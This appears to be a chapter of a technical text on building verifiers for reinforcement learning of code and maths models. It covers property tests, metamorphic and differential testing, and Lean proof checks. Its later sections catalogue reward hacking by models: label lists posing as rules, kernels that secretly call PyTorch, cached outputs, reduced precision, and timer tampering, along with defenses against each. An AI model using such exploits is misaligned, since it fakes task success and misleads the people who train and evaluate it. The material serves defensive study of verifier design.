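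According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a page of paper summaries from DAIR.AI, the verifier in this work relies on numerical integration. In such a check, the policy can propose an antiderivative F for a function f, and the verifier then picks an interval from a to b, estimates the area under f numerically, and compares it with F(b) − F(a). For f(x) = 2x cos(x²), the area between 0 and 1 is about 0.841. The correct answer, sin(x²), gives sin(1) − sin(0) = 0.841, while the wrong answer cos(x²) gives −0.460. Checking several random intervals makes an accidental match unlikely.

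Such a verifier has to allow for rounding when it compares values, but a generous tolerance would reward near misses. Rewarding near misses did lasting damage in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The verifier must also reject an answer that merely restates the question as "the integral of f from 0 to x", because that answer would pass every numerical comparison.

Simonds and Yoshiyama also trained the model on variants of each test question at test time. This raised accuracy on the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, from 73% to 90%. The model still got two questions wrong on the 2025 qualifying exam, according to the appendix of *LADDER*.

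### Testing a program on generated inputs

Most programming tasks have no known checker as strong as these, but they have properties that every correct output must satisfy. *Property-based testing* checks such properties on many generated inputs. The Haskell library QuickCheck introduced it in 2000, and the Hypothesis library later brought it to Python.

A property-based test has two parts, as Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. A *generator* draws inputs x that the program should be able to handle. An oracle then checks a property P on each input and the program's output f(x). Together they approximate the statement

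$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

or in words, the property holds for every input that meets the program's precondition. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. When an input fails, it looks for a smaller one that fails too, which helps a person find the bug.

The simplest reward is 1 if a rollout's program satisfies every property on every generated input, and 0 otherwise. A program that violates a property on a share q of the generator's inputs passes n independent tests with probability $(1-q)^n$. Because q depends on the generator, the generator matters as much as the property. For example, the interval-merging program with the < bug fails to merge intervals that touch. Suppose the generator makes two intervals by drawing endpoints at random and swapping them if they are out of order. With endpoints from 0 to 9, about one input in eight contains a touching pair,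 so 100 inputs almost certainly include one. With endpoints from 1 to 1,000,000, the chance that any of 100 inputs contains one is about one in 7,500.

A generator can also cause false negatives. If it produces [5, 2] as an interval, a correct program may crash or return nonsense, and the verifier will mark the program as incorrect.

### The interval task, property by property

The properties themselves can be too weak. The table below gives four conditions as an example, where "yes" means that the program meets the condition on every input. Two output intervals are *strictly disjoint* if they don't share even an endpoint.

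| Program | Sorted | Strictly disjoint | Covers every input point | Covers nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Returns one interval from the lowest start to the highest end | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Has the < bug | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Correct | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A verifier that tests only whether the output is sorted and disjoint rewards the empty list. Requiring the output to cover every input point rules that out, but a single interval spanning everything still passes. Requiring the output to cover exactly the same points as the input rules out the spanning interval, but the buggy program still passes because [1,3] and [3,5] together cover the same points as [1,5]. Only a test for strict disjointness catches the bug. The person writing that test could easily make the programmer's mistake and allow one interval to end where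 the next begins, and then the buggy program would pass every test.

Together, the four conditions allow only one answer. Neighboring output intervals are strictly disjoint, so there is a gap between them, and exact coverage means the input has the same gap. Each output interval must therefore be one complete unbroken stretch of the input, and sorting fixes the order. The verifier must also reject malformed intervals such as [7, 6], which cover nothing and could otherwise pad the list.

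The verifier can check coverage at finitely many points, even though an interval contains infinitely many, because coverage can only change at an endpoint. It lists all the endpoints in the input and output, then tests each one and the midpoint between each pair of neighbors. The midpoints are necessary because [1,3] and [4,5] cover the same whole numbers as [1,5], but not 3.5.

Giving partial credit for each property lets the policy learn even when no rollout succeeds, but it brings back the weakness of the separate checks. Suppose seven of eight rollouts crash and score 0, while the eighth returns an empty list and scores 0.75 for meeting three of four conditions. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the empty list gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get with the full reward. The policy may therefore learn to return an empty list.

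### Relations between outputs

Sometimes it is easy to say how two outputs should relate even when it is hard to judge either one alone. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines. Few people know whether sin(12) is −0.5365, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so the program should return the same value for 12 and π − 12. Similarly, in a network whose links work in both directions, the shortest route from a to b is as long as the shortest route from b to a.

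These are *metamorphic relations*, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define one as a necessary property

$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n, f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

of at least two inputs and their outputs. To use one, the verifier generates a *source input*, transforms it into a *follow-up input*, runs the program on both, and compares the outputs. A violation proves that something is wrong, though not which of the outputs is at fault. The reward can again be 1 if every relation holds on every generated pair.

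The interval task has several such relations. Shuffling the input should not change the output. Adding 10 to every input endpoint should add 10 to every output endpoint. Running the program on its own output should change nothing. The program with the < bug satisfies all three because it makes the same mistake each time. The verifier could expose the bug by splitting [1,5] into [1,3] and [3,5] and requiring the same output as before.

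A program that always returns the empty list satisfies all four relations, including the split, and a sine program that always returns 0 satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). Both programs produce equal outputs by ignoring the input, and a policy trained on such a reward may well learn to do the same. A metamorphic reward therefore needs at least one check that ties the output to its input, such as coverage or a few known values.

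A *round-trip check* applies an operation and then its inverse, and compares the result with the original input. For a compression program, the verifier generates files, compresses and decompresses them, and gives a reward if every file comes back unchanged. If the decompressor is already trusted, this is strong evidence that no information was lost. If the policy writes both halves, each can return its input unchanged and pass, so the verifier also has to test for compression, for example by limiting the size of the compressed file. Merging intervals can't be checked this way, because [1,5] could have come from [1,3] and [2,5] or from many other inputs.

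Trainers can apply the same idea to text. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes DuPO, a method that has a model recover the original input from its own output and rewards it for the quality of the reconstruction. In translation, for instance, a model that copied the source sentence as its output could reconstruct it perfectly, so such a reward needs a separate check that the output is in the target language.

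Relations also become less reliable when the outputs are prose. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 tests of three language models with 36 metamorphic relations, such as the rule that paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. Of 937 violations checked by hand, only about 62% were real errors. The rest were false alarms, for example because the paraphrase had changed the meaning or because both outputs were acceptable. If those 937 are typical, about 7% of all tests raised a false alarm. Trainers could probably tolerate that rate if the false alarms were random, but some paraphrasing rules may consistently fail on the same kinds of question.

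### Properties written by language models

Someone has to think of the properties, which has long kept property-based testing from wider use. Language models can now write the whole test, including the generator. Naziri and colleagues studied two tools that do this, using ten large programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC and Clang compilers and the PyTorch machine-learning library. Proptest-AI gives a model the documentation and asks for tests. Agentic-PBT lets a coding agent read the source code, run its tests, and revise any test whose failure it judges to be a false alarm.

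They classified 500 of the tests that Agentic-PBT wrote with Claude Opus 5, weighting the sample to represent all 2,622:

| What the test checks | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| A condition on a single output | 54% |
| A relation between two runs | 21% |
| Agreement with another implementation | 19% |
| A round trip | 3.5% |
| Only that the program doesn't crash | 1.5% |

The property came from the documentation in 78% of tests and from the code in 14%. A language model assigned these labels. A second model, from another company, labeled a smaller sample and matched the first on the kind of check in 82% of cases and on the property's source in 75%.

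Many of the failing tests were themselves wrong. Naziri and colleagues sampled 30 distinct failures from each tool and found that 9 of Agentic-PBT's and 4 of Proptest-AI's were real faults in the program. With such small samples, the true share for Agentic-PBT could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The tests were still useful after filtering. In a separate search for bugs, the researchers reviewed the candidates by hand and reported 180. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of them, 65 of which were new, and rejected 3. Of the 180, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, and a test that didn't check a property would have missed those 156.

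PostgreSQL and GCC are mature programs that meet most valid properties, so invalid tests account for a large share of their failures. A policy's programs are wrong much more often, and more of their failures would be real, so the 30% shouldn't be read as the accuracy of a reward. For training, it is more useful to know how often a generated property rejects a correct program. Even a low rate matters when a verifier uses several properties. If it uses five, and each has an independent 5% chance of being invalid in a way that rejects every correct program, the verifier rejects every correct program on about 23% of tasks. On those tasks J can't be positive, and it is negative if some wrong programs pass.

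Revising tests after a failure, as Agentic-PBT does, is also riskier in training. If an established library fails a test, the agent can reasonably suspect the test, but not if the program comes from a policy that is still learning. Even with established libraries, the agent can lose useful inputs. In one session on PyTorch, it found and reported a failure, then wrote a final test that no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure.

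Another risk is deriving the properties from the code under test. If the code consistently applies a wrong rule, the properties will contain that rule too. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 25 applications that other coding agents had built from written requirements. One agent derived its properties from the code. The other had to write properties from the requirements before it could look at the code. A language model that was not shown which agent had written each test reviewed the failing tests and counted 169 distinct bugs. Both agents found 70 of them, the requirements-first agent alone found 56, and the code-first agent alone found 43.

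The requirements-first agent needed 566 tests, while the code-reading agent needed 1,384. The bugs that only the requirements-first agent found were more often wrong calculations or steps that the requirements did not allow. The code-reading agent was better at finding inputs that crashed a component. On a second benchmark, both agents received ordinary library documentation and found mostly the same bugs. These results favor basing a reward on properties taken from the task description and using the policy's code only to look for inputs that might break it.

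### Generated properties as a training reward

Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, used generated properties in training itself. The task was to write code for 12 software libraries that the base model, Qwen3-32B, barely knew. It completed their function names correctly only 10.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the popular library NumPy. There were no human-written tests or usage examples, so an algorithm generated tests from the libraries' type annotations, which specify what kind of value each function takes and returns. The tests check the type and shape of the output, whether repeated runs give the same result, edge cases, and assertions in the library's own code.

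The execution part of the reward depends on how far a program gets:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Can't be parsed | 0 |
| Parses, but its imports fail | 0.1 |
| Fails while running | 0.3 |
| Runs but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns the right type of value | 0.7 |
| Passes the property tests | 1.0 |

Ordinary GRPO with this reward raised the share of tasks solved on the first attempt from 28.5% to 52.7%. Kadam's full method, which also teaches the policy reusable sequences of library calls, reached 61.4%. These scores could be inflated, because they come from the same kind of property tests that supplied the reward. To check this, Kadam also scored the models on 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials, comparing their output with that of the tutorial code. The untrained model solved 21.4% of these, ordinary GRPO 43.6% and the full method 51.8%. Ordinary GRPO gained 22 points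 on the tutorial tasks and 24 on the property tests, so most of its improvement was not an artifact of the property tests.

The tests are less reliable on longer programs. Of the solutions rewarded for passing them, 95.4% also matched the reference output when the task needed a single library call, but only 76.6% did when it needed a full program. The 0.7 reward for merely returning the right type has the partial-credit problem described above. When no rollout in a group passes the tests, a program that returns any value of the right type can get the highest advantage.

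It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the properties, because the reward also gives credit for parsing, importing and running, and a model unfamiliar with a library can learn a lot from those. The comparison between the two methods is also confounded, because the full method received extra rewards for concise code and for agreement among rollouts, and ordinary GRPO did not. A version of GRPO with the same rewards and the same progression from easy to hard tasks reached 55.4%, so the reusable sequences account for 6 of the 8.7 points.

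There is little other evidence on training with property rewards. Naziri, Shukla and their colleagues measured how well properties find bugs, and Terragni measured violations in finished models, but none of them trained a policy on the results. Their figures come from programs that nobody had optimized to pass the tests, and wrong programs may well pass more often once a policy is trained to pass them.

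### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) show how a policy can exploit a property that is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Their tasks describe a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and ask for a short logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the usual verifier runs the rule on the given trains and checks that it labels every one correctly, rather than comparing it with a reference answer.

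A list of the eastbound trains by name passes this check without containing any rule. Some models produced such a list. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", where each car belongs to only one train.

To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and run the same answer again. Colors and other features stay the same, so a rule about red cars still works, but a list of names no longer matches anything. This is a metamorphic relation, because renaming the objects should not affect whether the rule is right. Any answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming counts as a shortcut.

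The tests covered 16 model configurations on 1,000 tasks each. Models trained without RLVR never used the shortcut, while several trained with it did. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano used the shortcut 184 times, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting 59 times, and the full GPT-5 once. Across all tasks, GPT-5 mini never used it at the lowest reasoning setting, but used it 32 times at the medium setting and more than 80 times at the highest. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so the link to RLVR is partly an assumption. The open OLMo models allow a cleaner comparison. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 never used the shortcut, but OLMo-3.1, which had the same set-up and more RLVR, used it 13 times.

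The strongest evidence is an experiment that trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the original check, the reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that the reward kept rising while the score on renamed tasks leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart (the maximum reward was 10). When the renamed check supplied the reward, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

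Renaming closes this loophole, but perhaps not every similar one. An answer could describe each eastbound train by listing all its features, which would survive renaming and still explain nothing. The experiment also covers only one kind of task and one small model. Gupta and Joshi found seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each with one task or a few models. They describe structural checks like this one as task-specific.

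Where no such relation is available, trainers have used other models. Checks on instructions with an explicit constraint, like those in *Tulu 3*, have the same weakness. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes two earlier remedies: a learned model of human preferences and a language model that judges whether the reply does what the user asked. Both require running another model during training, and that model can make mistakes.

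### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A formal proof can pass an automatic check and still fail to solve the original problem. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check that translation. Lean proofs used to confirm a majority answer carry the same risk.

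Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. They ran automatic checks on 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. These include false alarms, as well as repeated warnings about problems that appear in more than one version. For 398 of the warnings, a computer proved that the problem statement was defective.

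Some defects come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. Other translations leave out a condition or part of the question. One problem in the collection CombiBench was *vacuous*, meaning that its hypotheses contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could solve it without doing the combinatorics. Many of the defects in another collection, ProverBench, were statements entered as axioms, which a prover can cite without proving them.

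Such defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven defects that made them impossible, and two provers solved none of them. After correction, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements weaker than the original problem raise scores instead, and the provers did worse on one collection after people repaired its weaker statements.

In training, an impossible statement mostly wastes computation, because every rollout fails and GRPO makes no update. A vacuous statement is more harmful, because it rewards the policy for finding the contradiction and may teach it to look for contradictions elsewhere. The audit did not measure this effect, but it does describe how at least three of the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in an older version of Lean that let an incomplete proof appear to succeed.

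A computer can detect some vacuous statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. A formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics, prompted the check. A translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary language had looked faithful, but a review of the proof showed that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other.

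Formal translations can contain mistakes even when people write and review them carefully. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people translated and reviewed by hand. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. In 7 more cases the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had incorporated 511 corrections of mistranslations by October 2026.

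The hardest mistakes to detect automatically may be statements that are meaningful and true but easier than the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case in which Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a problem from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly short proof of a supposedly hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement before rewarding the proof.

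## Comparing a new program with an existing one

Property checks only work if someone can state what every correct output has in common. If a program for the job already exists, the verifier can instead run it on any input and compare its output with that of the policy's program. This is called *differential testing*. William McKeeman described it under that name in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), after feeding randomly generated C programs to several compilers and comparing the results. Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle was an earlier form of the idea, but it required someone to write a second program just for the comparison, whereas McKeeman tested compilers that already existed.

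An existing program is useful for training when it works correctly but is written in the wrong language or runs too slowly. A company may want its C code translated into Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. A laboratory may want faster code for its GPUs, the highly parallel chips that run language models. The existing program then provides the expected outputs and, if the goal is speed, usually the time to beat.

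### The procedure and the reward

1. Choose inputs, from an existing test set or a generator.
2. Run both programs on each input.
3. Compare the outputs, exactly for text and whole numbers, and within a tolerance for results that involve rounding.
4. Give no reward if any pair of outputs differs. Otherwise reward the agreement, and if speed matters, also reward the *speedup*, which is the old program's running time divided by the new one's.

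*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure for assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. The policy received a C program and the assembly that gcc, a standard compiler, had produced from it at gcc's highest optimization level, and had to write assembly that ran faster. The reward was 0 if the new assembly failed any test, and its speedup otherwise.

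Under this reward, copying gcc's assembly safely earns about 1. The untrained model may have copied often, since 61.4% of its programs passed the tests but at least three-quarters of its answers brought no speedup. After training, the 25th-percentile speedup was 1.17, so the policy had learned to do more than copy. A version of the reward that gave partial credit for passing some tests produced a slightly lower average speedup, 1.38 instead of 1.46.

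For translation, *CODEPIVOT* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite, giving extra weight to programs that pass some tests but not all. Its 7-billion-parameter model translated Python into nine other languages better than DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times larger. Partial credit may matter more in translation because the model can't just copy its input.

Three projects trained models to write GPU code and used KernelBench, a benchmark in which each task comes with a working PyTorch program. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA, NVIDIA's language for its own GPUs, and let it revise each program after seeing the test results. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed its model earlier programs with their measured speeds and had it analyze why some were faster before writing its own. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5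 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton, another language for GPU code. The project took its training tasks from public code and kept KernelBench for evaluation.

In the table, s is the speedup of a program that passed the comparison. The "before" figures for CUDA-L1 come from a model that had already trained on correct programs but not yet on speed.

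| Model | Program to beat | Reward | Correct, before and after | Speedup, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder | gcc's output | s | 61.4%, 95.0% | 1.10, 1.46 |
| Kevin | PyTorch | 0.3 + s | 56%, 82% | 0.53, 1.10 |
| CUDA-L1 | PyTorch | s, with extremes clipped | 98.8%, 99.6% | 1.36, 3.12 |
| GPT-5 | PyTorch's compiler | 1/(1 + e^(0.8 − s)) | 43.7%, 77.0% | 0.73, 0.81 |

The speedups in different rows are not comparable. Wei and colleagues count a failed or slower program as a speedup of 1, because a user could keep the old program. Baronio and colleagues count a failure as 0 but take the best of 16 attempts with eight revisions each. Averaged over the attempts, Kevin was correct 46% of the time and its speedup was only 0.40. CUDA-L1's average speedup was 3.12 but its median was 1.42, because a few very fast programs raised the average. GPT-5 became much more reliable, but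 its correct programs were still slower on average than those PyTorch's compiler produces automatically. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to their reward, which gives a correct program about 0.55 for only matching the compiler's speed.

### Inputs that nobody tried

Two programs can agree on every tested input and still differ on another. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs always agree, so Wei and colleagues relied on tests that ran 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches in their evaluation programs. Tests with high coverage can still miss bugs. In the interval task, a single test with one overlapping pair and one separate pair runs every line and both outcomes of the comparison, but it misses the < bug because no two intervals touch.

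*Fuzzing*, which generates many varied inputs automatically, searches more widely. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed translations of 16 scientific programs from CUDA into OpenMP, which runs on a wider range of hardware. One program simulates neurons that can't fire again for a short time after each spike. In one translation of it, the model had left out the line that counts down this recovery time. The translation agreed with the original on the developers' three inputs, the largest of which simulated 500,000 neurons, but failed on a generated input with 1,280 neurons and one time step.

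They sorted the errors that the compiler did not catch into six kinds, including dropped statements, loops that stop too early, and two-dimensional positions reduced to one dimension. The developers' inputs exposed none of them. For a program that performs convolution, an operation common in image recognition, 94% of one model's translations compiled but none were correct. Some other zero scores are harder to interpret because, for at least three programs, including the neuron simulation, the original failed on some generated inputs that translations passed.

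*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) fuzzed translations of 50 mostly short C files into Rust. With five tries per file and up to four rounds of corrections per try, GPT-4o mini could be expected to produce code that compiled for every file, but code that also survived fuzzing for only 79%. The study had no developer-written tests to compare with, so the gap shows only how much fuzzing adds to compilation. Some failures came from the fuzzing rather than the translation. Fuzzing broke down almost every time for two files, in one case because the model sometimes turned a C macro into a Rust function and the fuzzer then couldn't find a matching function in the C code. A translation that survives may still be wrong, since the fuzzer stops at a time limit, and Weiss and colleagues call survival a strong indication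 of equivalence rather than a proof.

Fuzzing this thoroughly is too slow for every rollout. Ludwig and colleagues fuzzed each version of a program for about 2.5 hours. At that rate, a training step with 512 rollouts, the number DeepSeek used, would take about 1,280 hours of computation. Trainers would have to fuzz much more briefly, or run the long searches on only a sample of rollouts.

### How close is close enough

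Two correct programs can give slightly different numbers because computers round after each operation. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Fast GPU code often adds numbers in a different order from the original, so an exact comparison would reject many correct programs.

Tehrani and colleagues accept a new program if every value it returns is within 0.001 of the old program's. A fixed limit like this is too loose for small numbers and too strict for large ones. If the correct values all lie between 0 and 0.001, a program that returns only zeros passes. Near one million, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so even the smallest rounding difference makes a program fail.

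The limit can instead depend on the task. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of GPU code, sets the limit for most tasks by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs to find how much tolerance it needs, then adding a margin of 25%. It also rejects outputs that are all zeros when the reference's are not. Ludwig and colleagues mostly used the checks that each program's developers had written, reasoning that the developers know what accuracy the application needs.

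### Faults in the old program

Differential testing rewards agreement with the old program even where the old program is wrong. If the existing interval-merging program has the < bug, a correct replacement gets no reward once any test contains touching intervals, while a replacement with the same bug gets the full reward.

More testing makes this worse. When a generator makes two intervals with endpoints from 0 to 9, about one input in eight contains a touching pair. A correct replacement therefore passes a test of 10 generated inputs about 26% of the time, and almost never passes a test of 100. The extra inputs that would expose a new fault also make it nearly certain that a program that repairs the old one gets no reward.

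Whether this counts as an error depends on the task. Wei and colleagues took their expected outputs from the original programs, many of which were failed submissions to programming contests. That is reasonable for an optimizer, which is meant to preserve behavior. A company replacing its billing system may want the old bugs removed, or it may need to keep them because other software depends on them, and comparing outputs doesn't show which is the case.

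If the new program shouldn't reproduce the old one's bugs, property checks can show which program is wrong in some of the cases where they disagree. The old program's output for touching intervals is not strictly disjoint, so the old program is wrong on that input. The verifier can then drop the input or check only the new output's properties. Similarly, Weiss and colleagues count a crash against the Rust code only if the C code doesn't crash too.

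An old program may also do useful things that don't show up in its outputs. For example, compilers can add *stack canaries*, values that reveal when a program has written past the end of a block of memory, an error that attackers often exploit. Removing them saves a little time and doesn't change the outputs on ordinary inputs. Wei and colleagues found nine kinds of change in assembly written by Claude Opus 4, including this one. That model was not trained on their reward, but the reward would encourage the same change.

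### Gaming the comparison of outputs

The easiest way for a new program to match the old one's output is to run the old one. When Baronio and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its programs often called or copied the PyTorch version instead of replacing it. They attribute this to a mismatch between the model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks, which GRPO amplifies. If only one rollout in a group passes, and it does so by calling the old program, it gets a very large advantage, however slow it is.

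They switched to a stronger model, but it still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the compute-heavy ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators. This prevents that shortcut, but it also rules out programs that sensibly reuse a fast library routine for part of the job.

Tehrani and colleagues found six variants of the trick. In the simplest, the program just calls PyTorch. In the other five, it also contains custom GPU code, but PyTorch still computes the result. The custom code may copy that result, add zero to it, compute something the program discards, or never run. Their first defense traces references through the program and gives zero reward if nothing leads to any custom code. This catches programs whose custom code is missing or never referred to, but not those whose custom code only copies a result. For the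 remaining variants, they use GPT-5 as a judge, with a list of known tricks and a category for new ones. The policy is also a version of GPT-5, so the two may share blind spots.

In some KernelBench tasks, a program could skip the computation and still match the reference on every input, for example because the correct output was a constant. Tehrani and colleagues removed these tasks from the version they used for evaluation.

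In the CUDA-L1 runs, some programs stored an output and returned it again when a later input occupied the same place in memory. Li and colleagues found that the stored output was sometimes within the tolerance, so it passed the comparison even though it belonged to a different input. This is most likely when the output hardly depends on the input. For instance, the averages of two sets of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by less than 0.001 about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues count a program as correct only if it agrees with the existing one on 1,000 random inputs, whereas earlier work used five. A program that returns a stored average would usually pass a test with five inputs but fail one with 1,000. Testing it on inputs with clearly different averages would expose it at once.

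Programs can also exploit the tolerance by lowering the precision. A program that should calculate with 32-bit numbers uses 16-bit ones, which is faster, and then converts the result back to 32 bits. Not everyone would call this cheating, and Lin and colleagues allow it on some tasks if the result meets a tight tolerance. But if the tolerance is looser than users need, training rewards programs that gain speed by losing accuracy users wanted to keep.

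### Gaming the clock

A program that computes everything correctly can still appear faster than it is. Early in the CUDA-L1 project, 82 of 250 generated programs did part of their work where the timer wasn't recording, which produced an entirely false 18-fold speedup. Li and colleagues fixed this by making the timer wait for all of a program's work to finish. Other programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users found this problem, and the verifier now confirms that the output is an ordinary, fully computed array before stopping the timer.

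A false speedup also makes training penalize correct programs in the same group. Suppose seven correct rollouts have a speedup of 1 and an eighth manipulates the timer so that it reports 18. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training makes the seven correct programs less likely. A formula that levels off at high speedups, like the one for GPT-5, would give the same advantages, because GRPO rescales whatever difference is left. It would only keep a false speedup of 18 from getting a much higher reward than a real speedup of 5.

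*SOL-ExecBench* has the most detailed counts of such exploits. They come from agents that were optimizing GPU code, not from reinforcement learning. Of all the programs the agents submitted, Lin and colleagues rejected 589, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation:

| Exploit | Rejected programs | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the precision | 259 | The comparison of outputs |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 | The speed measurement |
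| Doing work that the timer doesn't record | 100 | The speed measurement |
| Returning stored results while the clock runs | 67 | The speed measurement |
| Other | 29 | Mostly the speed measurement |

44% of the rejected programs exploited the comparison of outputs, and at least 51% exploited the speed measurement. Programs that reused stored results count as timing exploits here because they computed a correct answer for the correctness check and then reused it in the timed runs. The counts include only exploits that the checks caught, so the true rate could be higher.

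Each defense targets a particular trick. The verifier supplies fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses for every timed run to prevent programs from reusing stored results. It also checks that nothing has replaced the timing functions, watches for extra threads, and runs each program in a separate process. A language model reads the code for anything these checks would miss, and people review programs before they become new baselines. Some of the rules have drawbacks. For example, the verifier bans CUDA streams, which let a GPU do several things at once, because programs can hide work in them. This also excludes programs that use streams legitimately.

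Unusually large speedups should be checked, but some are real. One CUDA-L1 program ran 64 times faster than the original because the original multiplied by a full matrix that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal, and the new program used only the diagonal. Li and colleagues remeasure any speedup above 3 times on a second GPU, which catches random timing errors but not a trick that works on every GPU. To catch such tricks, a second model inspects the code when the reward jumps and compares it with the three most similar known exploits.

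*SOL-ExecBench* also compares each running time with a physical limit, the least time the hardware needs for the task. It estimates this limit from the number of calculations, the amount of data to move, and the chip's maximum rates for both. A program that appears to beat the limit has probably manipulated the timing or skipped some of the work. But the estimate doesn't account for the values in the data, and a program can legitimately save work if many of them are repeated. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the program and the estimate.

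## Generating tests before training

Differential testing requires a program that already does the job, and most new programming tasks don't come with one. Trainers can instead have a language model write a test suite for each task before training starts, then run every rollout's program on it. The usual reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Because the suite stays fixed, trainers can spend much more computation on building it than on a check that runs again at every step. But any mistake in the suite also remains throughout training.

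### Inputs and expected outputs

A test needs an input and some way to judge the result, which in these suites is usually an expected output. The two require different information. For the interval task, anyone can write down [1,3] and [3,5] as an input, but knowing that the program should return [1,5] requires solving the task. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to 95 sources on the subject.

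Language models are fairly good at producing inputs, especially if they write a program that generates them. A model that types out a tree with thousands of nodes will probably break the format somewhere, while a short program can generate as many valid trees as needed. Expected outputs are harder, and they can come from several places:

| Source of the expected output | What the task must supply | Main weakness |
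|---|---|---|
| A language model predicts it | A description | The model works it out without running anything |
| A model writes a slow but simple program and runs it | A description | Misreading the description can make every output wrong |
| Several model-written programs agree on it | A description | The programs can share a mistake |
| Known correct programs produce it | One or more correct programs | Few tasks outside programming contests have them |

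As with generated properties, small error rates add up. If each of 16 expected outputs has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the suite rejects every correct program on about 15% of tasks. At a 5% chance, this rises to 56%. Most of these suites also reject the incorrect programs, so they provide no training signal. A slow program that misreads the description is rarer but more harmful, because it rewards rollouts that make the same mistake.

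### Predicted outputs

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict the expected outputs of tests. They started from 124,006 Python questions in public datasets, each paired with a program. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question as a self-contained problem and predicted the outputs of about 20 tests for it. The model used the paired programs only to write the problems, and the finished dataset doesn't include them. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote one program for each problem, and the researchers deleted every test that this program failed. They also dropped problems with fewer than five tests left. This filtering removed about 39% of the tests and left 87,149 problems with an average of 16 tests each.

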